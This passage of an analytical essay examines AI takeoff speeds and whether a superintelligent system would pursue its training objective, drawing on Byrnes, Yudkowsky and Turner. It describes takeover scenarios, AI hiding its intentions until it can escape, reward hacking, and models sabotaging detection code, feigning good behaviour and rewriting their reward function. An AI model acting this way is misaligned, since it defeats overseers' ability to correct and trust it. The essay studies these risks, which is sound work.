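Since entering the field, 69% had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence". The authors cautioned that these people may have come to think other catastrophes would happen first, without finding a fast takeoff any less plausible. The survey also didn't ask where the system's hostile goals came from, so we can't tell how many respondents had the outer-misaligned version in mind. In 2025, Byrnes guessed that more than 95% of people in the field thought language models were on a smooth path to superintelligence, which is a much rougher indication of later opinion.

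### The lead-time test

Whether one system can pull away depends on how long its jump takes and how far behind in time its rivals are. If the rivals follow the same path at the same pace, the jump has to be shorter than their lag, or they will have begun the same jump before the leader finishes. The table gives the share of the jump that a rival has completed when the leader finishes.

| Rival's lag | Two-week jump | Six-month takeoff | Two-year takeoff |
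|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Three months | Starts 11 weeks later | 50% | 88% |
| Six months | Starts 24 weeks later | Just starting | 75% |

The leading public models were very close in capability in late 2026. The research group Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks, five points above the previous record. Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is roughly four months of progress. Eight days after the release, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied it.

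Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are further back. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best Chinese one about three months behind the best closed models and the best American one about six. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI (October 2026) found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, which matters more for a takeover than the skills most benchmarks measure.

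A two-week jump would therefore leave every open-weight developer behind, but perhaps not the other leading company. In a two-year takeoff, all of them would still be competing.

These figures have weaknesses. The percentages measure time, and if progress speeds up sharply, most of the gain in ability may come in the last few weeks. Public scores also depend on when companies choose to release their models. OpenAI, for example, used an unreleased version of Astra for mathematical research last summer (Willison, 2026). The leader's real advantage could be months longer than the public one, or its rivals could have equally good unreleased models.

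The gaps are also weak evidence about Byrnes's scenario, where the important question is how long a second team would need to discover the same new kind of AI. Byrnes worries that researchers are already publishing parts of it in papers and code that few people notice. If so, a second team might discover it soon after the first.

### A world that has been watching

The brain-in-a-box scenario assumes that the jump comes in a world AI has hardly changed, which no longer describes the world very well. More than a billion people use AI, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* draws on an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months.

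Greenblatt counts heavy investment as evidence for gradual progress, because gradualists predicted it and people who expected a sudden jump made almost no prediction about it. But he thinks it should shift the odds only by a factor of about two. Someone who was 90% confident in a sudden takeoff would still be about 82% confident.

There have been visible accidents as well. OpenAI called the July 2026 break-in by its agents a "warning shot", the Los Angeles Times (November 2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI*. Such events make it unlikely that a takeover attempt would come before the world had considered the possibility, but they don't guarantee a good response. Yudkowsky's example in 2021 was Covid, which governments handled at their usual pace even though everybody could see it coming in waves.

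Economic growth has so far supported Christiano's view less than investment has. Output must grow about 19% a year to double in four years, and the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, November 2026). A gradual takeoff could still be in its early stages. The growth so far is also consistent with Yudkowsky's prediction that growth will stay on trend until the end, though it's hard to see what could confirm that prediction in time to be useful.

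The best remaining reason to expect a jump is that AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. Progress could be gradual until AI takes over most of that research, then speed up greatly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how many experts began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion in early 2026, after a year of scepticism. An earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson followed this pattern of gradual progress and then acceleration. As summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

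A late jump of this kind would start inside a large company with many chips, and its closest rivals would have AI researchers of their own. It would meet Clarke and Martin's requirement of a sudden jump, but not their requirement that the world still be much like it was in 2021.

### Are language models limited to what people know?

Byrnes's case depends on language models stalling before they reach superintelligence. If they don't stall, superintelligence would come from the large, closely watched companies that already build them. The 2026 results in mathematics are a serious test of his view that imitation won't take these models far beyond what people know.

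In February, a challenge called First Proof gave AI models a week to solve ten research questions that mathematicians had picked because the answers were unlikely to be in the training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). By July, AI systems had made significant contributions on their own. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) gives one on the unit distance problem as an example. OpenAI then published ten results, each costing less than $2,000, on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison pointed out that OpenAI didn't disclose how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve.

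The pace has since increased. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong, December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November.

These results refute the claim that language models can only repeat what people already know, but Byrnes's position is narrower. In an interview early in 2026, he said he should never have predicted that language models would "plateau", and accepted that one might come up with an important new mathematical concept. He doubted that it could then spend months exploring that concept and building others on it if its weights never changed and it had to hold everything in its working text. His test is whether millions of AI systems, sealed in a box for thousands of years without new data, would invent a civilisation's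 worth of knowledge, as humans did.

Byrnes developed the argument further in March, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He argues that imitation alone can't teach a model to keep learning, and that if a language model did learn continually, the ability would come from extra code that gathers new data and retrains the model. He left open whether such a system could work.

That concession matters because a company could let a million copies of one model work for a week, check what they produce and train the next model on the best of it. Byrnes doubts that this would work for long, because mistakes would get into the training data and lead to more mistakes. His objection is weakest in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof before anyone trains on it. It is stronger in fields where nobody can quickly tell a good idea from a bad one. He made both statements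 before the summer's results. A model that built a new field of mathematics over several months would be much stronger evidence against him than another solved problem.

A new kind of AI might also build on today's models. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the discoveries that led to those models, from neural networks in the 1950s to chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. The two most recent, training on human feedback and chain-of-thought reasoning, were additions to existing language models. If the next discovery is too, the companies that already have the models and chips will be the first to use it, much as Greenblatt expects.

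### Whether the danger depends on a jump

Yudkowsky and Soares's book started a dispute in 2025 about how much of the case for danger depends on a sudden jump. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book in the magazine Asterisk, thought its argument relied on one. The claim that developers get only one real try is most convincing if the first dangerous system is very different from everything before it. If each system is only a little more capable than the last, developers can find a fault in one, fix it and apply most of what they learned to the next.

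Max Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, disagreed, arguing that however gradual progress is, there must be a first system that could defeat humanity if it tried, and nobody can safely test their methods on such a system beforehand. Critics also objected to the book's suggestion that AI would far surpass people very soon after matching them, since in most fields AI has taken years or even decades to do so. The book's defenders asked whether that was a flaw in the argument or only in the wording.

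Collier is right that smaller steps make earlier tests more informative, but how much more depends on whether a system's behaviour changes as gradually as its ability. Yudkowsky gave a reason in 2021 to think it might not. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to behave, because its operators would catch it if it didn't, but an AI that can hide everything no longer has that reason. Tests of the first could therefore be badly misleading about the second, even if the two differ only slightly in ability.

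A slow takeoff has its own dangers. Several misaligned systems might be active at once, and any well-aligned ones would have to compete with them. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to go well overall but isn't clearly safer in every respect.

A gradual takeoff may still be short. If training a successor takes three months, developers would have two generations to learn from in a six-month takeoff and eight in a two-year one. Eight chances to find and fix a fault are far better than none, provided developers are willing to stop and use them. A company with a rival three months behind could lose its lead by stopping for one generation.

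## Would the system pursue the objective it was trained on?

What a system does with its lead depends on what it wants, however quickly it gets ahead. In the outer-misaligned scenario, the system wants what its objective function rewarded.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom illustrates the danger with goals that a system achieves in ways nobody wanted. A system whose goal is to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Ruling out one method leaves others open, so if its programmers forbid it to touch facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. A system whose goal is to make people happy implants electrodes in their pleasure centres.

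The paperclip maximiser differs slightly because it doesn't twist the meaning of its goal. It makes as many paperclips as it can, and since the goal has no upper limit, it eventually uses up everything on Earth, including people.

Ngo argues that a superintelligence would know that someone who asks for smiles doesn't want paralysis, but wouldn't care. Bostrom had already made much the same point: the system's goal is to make people happy, not to do what its programmers meant when they wrote that goal down. Understanding people would even help such a system, because it could predict what would alarm them. So the fact that today's language models understand such requests is only a weak argument against the scenario. The harder question is whether training a system on an objective makes that objective its goal, and some of the people most worried about a sudden takeover think it doesn't.

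### What the paperclips were meant to show

Clarke and Martin name Yudkowsky among those who worry more about the inner-misaligned version. He is most concerned that a system will learn to do something random, rather than successfully pursue a badly chosen objective.

He even rejects the usual reading of the paperclip example, that the danger comes from asking an AI for paperclips. *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* quotes his complaint on Twitter in October 2022 that the lesson people draw from this reading is "false and not valuable". In his version, developers try to teach an AI something sensible, perhaps to obey orders safely. It misbehaves, and they patch every fault they can see. Eventually it understands people well enough to predict what they will reward, and it seems to behave well, so they make it bigger. By then its real goal has come from some accident of training,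 and the most efficient way to satisfy that goal happens to be a tiny molecular structure shaped roughly like a paperclip.

One reader wondered why Yudkowsky had waited a decade to correct almost everybody. It is also unclear who came up with the example. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both have claims dating from 2003, and Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports a debate in which Yudkowsky and the futurist Anders Sandberg each said that he might have thought of it first. Bostrom's version is the one that spread and the one that matches Clarke and Martin's scenario.

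Yudkowsky gives his reasons in *AGI Ruin* (2022). One is a comparison with evolution, which he calls the only known case of an optimisation process producing general intelligence. He argues that humans didn't end up pursuing the objective evolution optimised for, and that the mismatch stayed mostly hidden until a late, rapid burst of technological progress, which included contraception. He also argues that developers have no general way to give a system a particular goal or to check that it has one. They can score only the system's behaviour, and a system with a different goal might behave just as well in order to fool them.

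Yudkowsky doesn't think a faithfully learned objective would be safe either. A reward signal is only a measurement, and a powerful system can get a high reading by deceiving or replacing the people who supply it. Nobody knows of a rule for scoring a webcam picture under which a high score would guarantee that the people outside the frame are safe. Human judges also make predictable mistakes, and a system that learned their judgements perfectly would learn to exploit those mistakes.

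Yudkowsky thinks developers can't yet cause the disaster in the outer-misaligned scenario, because they don't know how to choose a superintelligence's goal. They would need that skill to train one to pursue production and nothing else. The fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For".

### Turner's argument about reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and receives a number, the reward, that reflects how well it did. The reward function, the rule that produces this number, is the objective function for this kind of training. Textbooks often describe the system as trying to maximise reward. Alex Turner, whose doctorate was on reinforcement learning theory, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that this misdescribes what training does.

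Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that ran in the robot's network just beforehand, such as those for recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot wasn't thinking about the button, so training doesn't strengthen thoughts about it. The robot may later work out what the button does, but by then it cares about putting rubbish in the bin. If it pressed the button itself, it would train itself to care about button-pressing and less rubbish would end up in the bin, so it has a reason to leave the button alone.

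Turner argues that training selects for everything that goes along with reward just as strongly as it selects for getting a lot of reward, in reply to the objection that it selects for systems that do the latter. If a system gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching the goal and reaching red things equally.

"The objective the system was trained on" can mean either the score itself or whatever the score was measuring, such as rubbish in bins or goods leaving a factory. Turner's argument is mainly against expecting a system to want the score. Clarke and Martin's system wants what the score was measuring, and Turner's robot could easily end up wanting that too. But on his account, nothing guarantees that it will want production rather than one of the many things that accompanied production in training.

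The best reply is that Turner's argument may not apply to systems that plan. He later added a note limiting the post to methods that adjust behaviour directly, without using a model of the world to plan. A system that does plan may search for the plan it predicts will bring the most reward, even one it has never tried. Critics argued that people do this for important decisions and that any very capable AI would too. *When is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the writer Gwern Branwen thinks reward is the target for a broad range of methods, and asks whether anyone has a proof. Ngo thought Turner had a good point but stated it far too strongly.

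Turner has since partly revised his view. He had assumed that a system would form its main values before it had any idea of reward, as children do. But language models have already read about reward by the time reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it from the start. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that puts its reward signal first. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic trained a model on a series of increasingly serious ways to cheat and then gave it a chance to rewrite its own reward function. The model rewrote it in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

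### Byrnes brings back the literal genie

Byrnes makes the strongest modern case for the outer-misaligned version in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He acknowledges that researchers now treat the idea of an AI that follows its instructions to the letter almost as a joke. He thinks they are right about current language models but wrong about what will come after them.

His argument starts from the claim that language models get most of their abilities from imitation, which also gives them human habits and desires. In his made-up example, a model has to prove a difficult theorem. Its chance of success is 1 in 10⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after learning to imitate text, 1% after training on human feedback and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On those numbers, imitation supplies 47 of the roughly 49 factors of ten by which the model's chance of success improves.

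The brain-like AI that Byrnes expects wouldn't imitate anyone in this way. If it saw a man queuing for ice cream, it would learn that queuing gets you ice cream, but this wouldn't make it want to queue or want the others in the line to like it. All its desires would ultimately come from a reward function written in code, and the code would shape them regardless of what the programmers intended. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) calls such systems "ruthless-ifiers". If one is given the harmless idea that it is good for a person to be happy, it will look for whatever makes happiness most probable, which might mean drugging the person by force.

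Byrnes argues in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* that punishing bad behaviour wouldn't solve this. A reward function based only on what a system does can't punish a lie that nobody detects, so the system learns that getting caught is bad. Setting traps for the system has the same weakness. A prisoner who is caught and punished for several escape attempts still wants to leave, but gets better at telling a real opportunity from a false one.

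The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton have proposed letting users' feedback adjust the reward function over time. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes argues that this won't work. Developers have always improved reward functions by watching a system misbehave and then correcting the function, and he expects that to fail once a system can hide its intentions until it is able to escape.

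Byrnes disagrees with Yudkowsky about the comparison with evolution. Evolution shaped human desires indirectly, by producing innate drives such as hunger, which then shaped what each person came to want over a lifetime. Byrnes expects programmers to write the drives directly, which leaves one step where things can go wrong instead of two. The systems he envisions also keep learning as they work, so each new experience pulls their goals back towards the reward function.

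One of the two exceptions Byrnes allows is a problem for the outer-misaligned version of the scenario. Correction comes too late if the system has already done something that nobody can undo, such as escaping or editing its reward function. A takeover is that kind of action, so the system might be acting on a goal that has drifted from its reward function when it takes over. Byrnes counts both inner and outer misalignment as real problems, and has emphasised the outer kind partly because other researchers neglect it.

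One reader suggested replacing the code with a trained judge as intelligent as the system, since checking work is often easier than doing it. Byrnes answered that a judge able to follow the system's plans would have to be a trustworthy AI as powerful as the system, which nobody knows how to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek faced a milder form of this problem when it trained its R1-Zero model, and avoided learned judges because it found that the model might exploit them in large-scale training.

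Another reader argued that reinforcement learning on top of a language model might produce a capable planner that still has roughly human goals. Byrnes expects the human influence to wear off as developers add more reinforcement learning. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how fast it happens, and the speed matters a lot. Shapira shares Byrnes's pessimism but has found recent models reassuring. In *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, an interview with Byrnes from early 2026, Shapira says it has been easier than he thought to build agents that do a job, stop and wait for the next instruction. Byrnes replied that he expects the dangerous systems to be a different kind.

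### What recent models seem to be after

No leading company trains its main model on anything as simple as "maximise production". Companies first train a model on text, then on people's ratings, tasks with checkable answers and often written principles. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, for example, largely explains why the model should act in certain ways. These influences can conflict, so it is often hard to say what "the trained objective" would be. But models do show some of the behaviour at issue, especially reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designers intended.

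Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) describes the most informative experiment. Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about how to appear better behaved than it was in half its answers.

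Training rewarded the cheating but not the sabotage, so only the cheating fits pursuit of the trained objective. Another result is stronger evidence against a simple outer-misaligned reading. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated almost all the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%, even though the reward was the same. This is closer to Turner's view, in which the thoughts that accompany a rewarded action matter as well as the reward.

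A model's written reasoning doesn't establish what goal the model is pursuing, even when it openly mentions reward. Turner points out that a model which writes that some step will bring more reward may be using the word loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about how AIs reason, or seeking reward as a means to some further goal. Only a model that sought reward for its own sake would be pursuing the score, and even then its goal would be the score itself, not a product such as paperclips.

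### What depends on the answer

Clarke and Martin doubt that the source of the goal would change how a takeover unfolds, except that there may be an early chance to bargain or make threats. That chance looks best with a system that wants a high score, because its developers would give up almost nothing by providing one. The chance would last only until the system could take control of the scoring.

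The answer matters much more for the choice of research. If systems come to want what their reward functions measure, the reward function is the most useful thing to work on. Byrnes does this by studying how the brain's reward system makes people care about one another. He guesses that the relevant part amounts to dozens or hundreds of lines of code, and that it responds to what a person is thinking as well as to what they do. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, identifies a more ordinary fault, which is that people's reward functions often mix what they want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. "Maximise production" is an example, since hardly anyone wants production except for what it provides.

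Turner drew the opposite conclusion in 2022. He advised researchers to stop looking for an objective that is safe to maximise and instead study how training builds a system's values. On both his view and Yudkowsky's, a perfect reward function might still produce a system with the wrong goal, and researchers would need a way to look inside it and check.

A sudden jump makes this difference more important, because developers would have to find either kind of fault before the jump. They can at least read a reward function before training starts and ask what a ruthless system would do to maximize it, but a goal that emerges by accident during training isn't written down anywhere.
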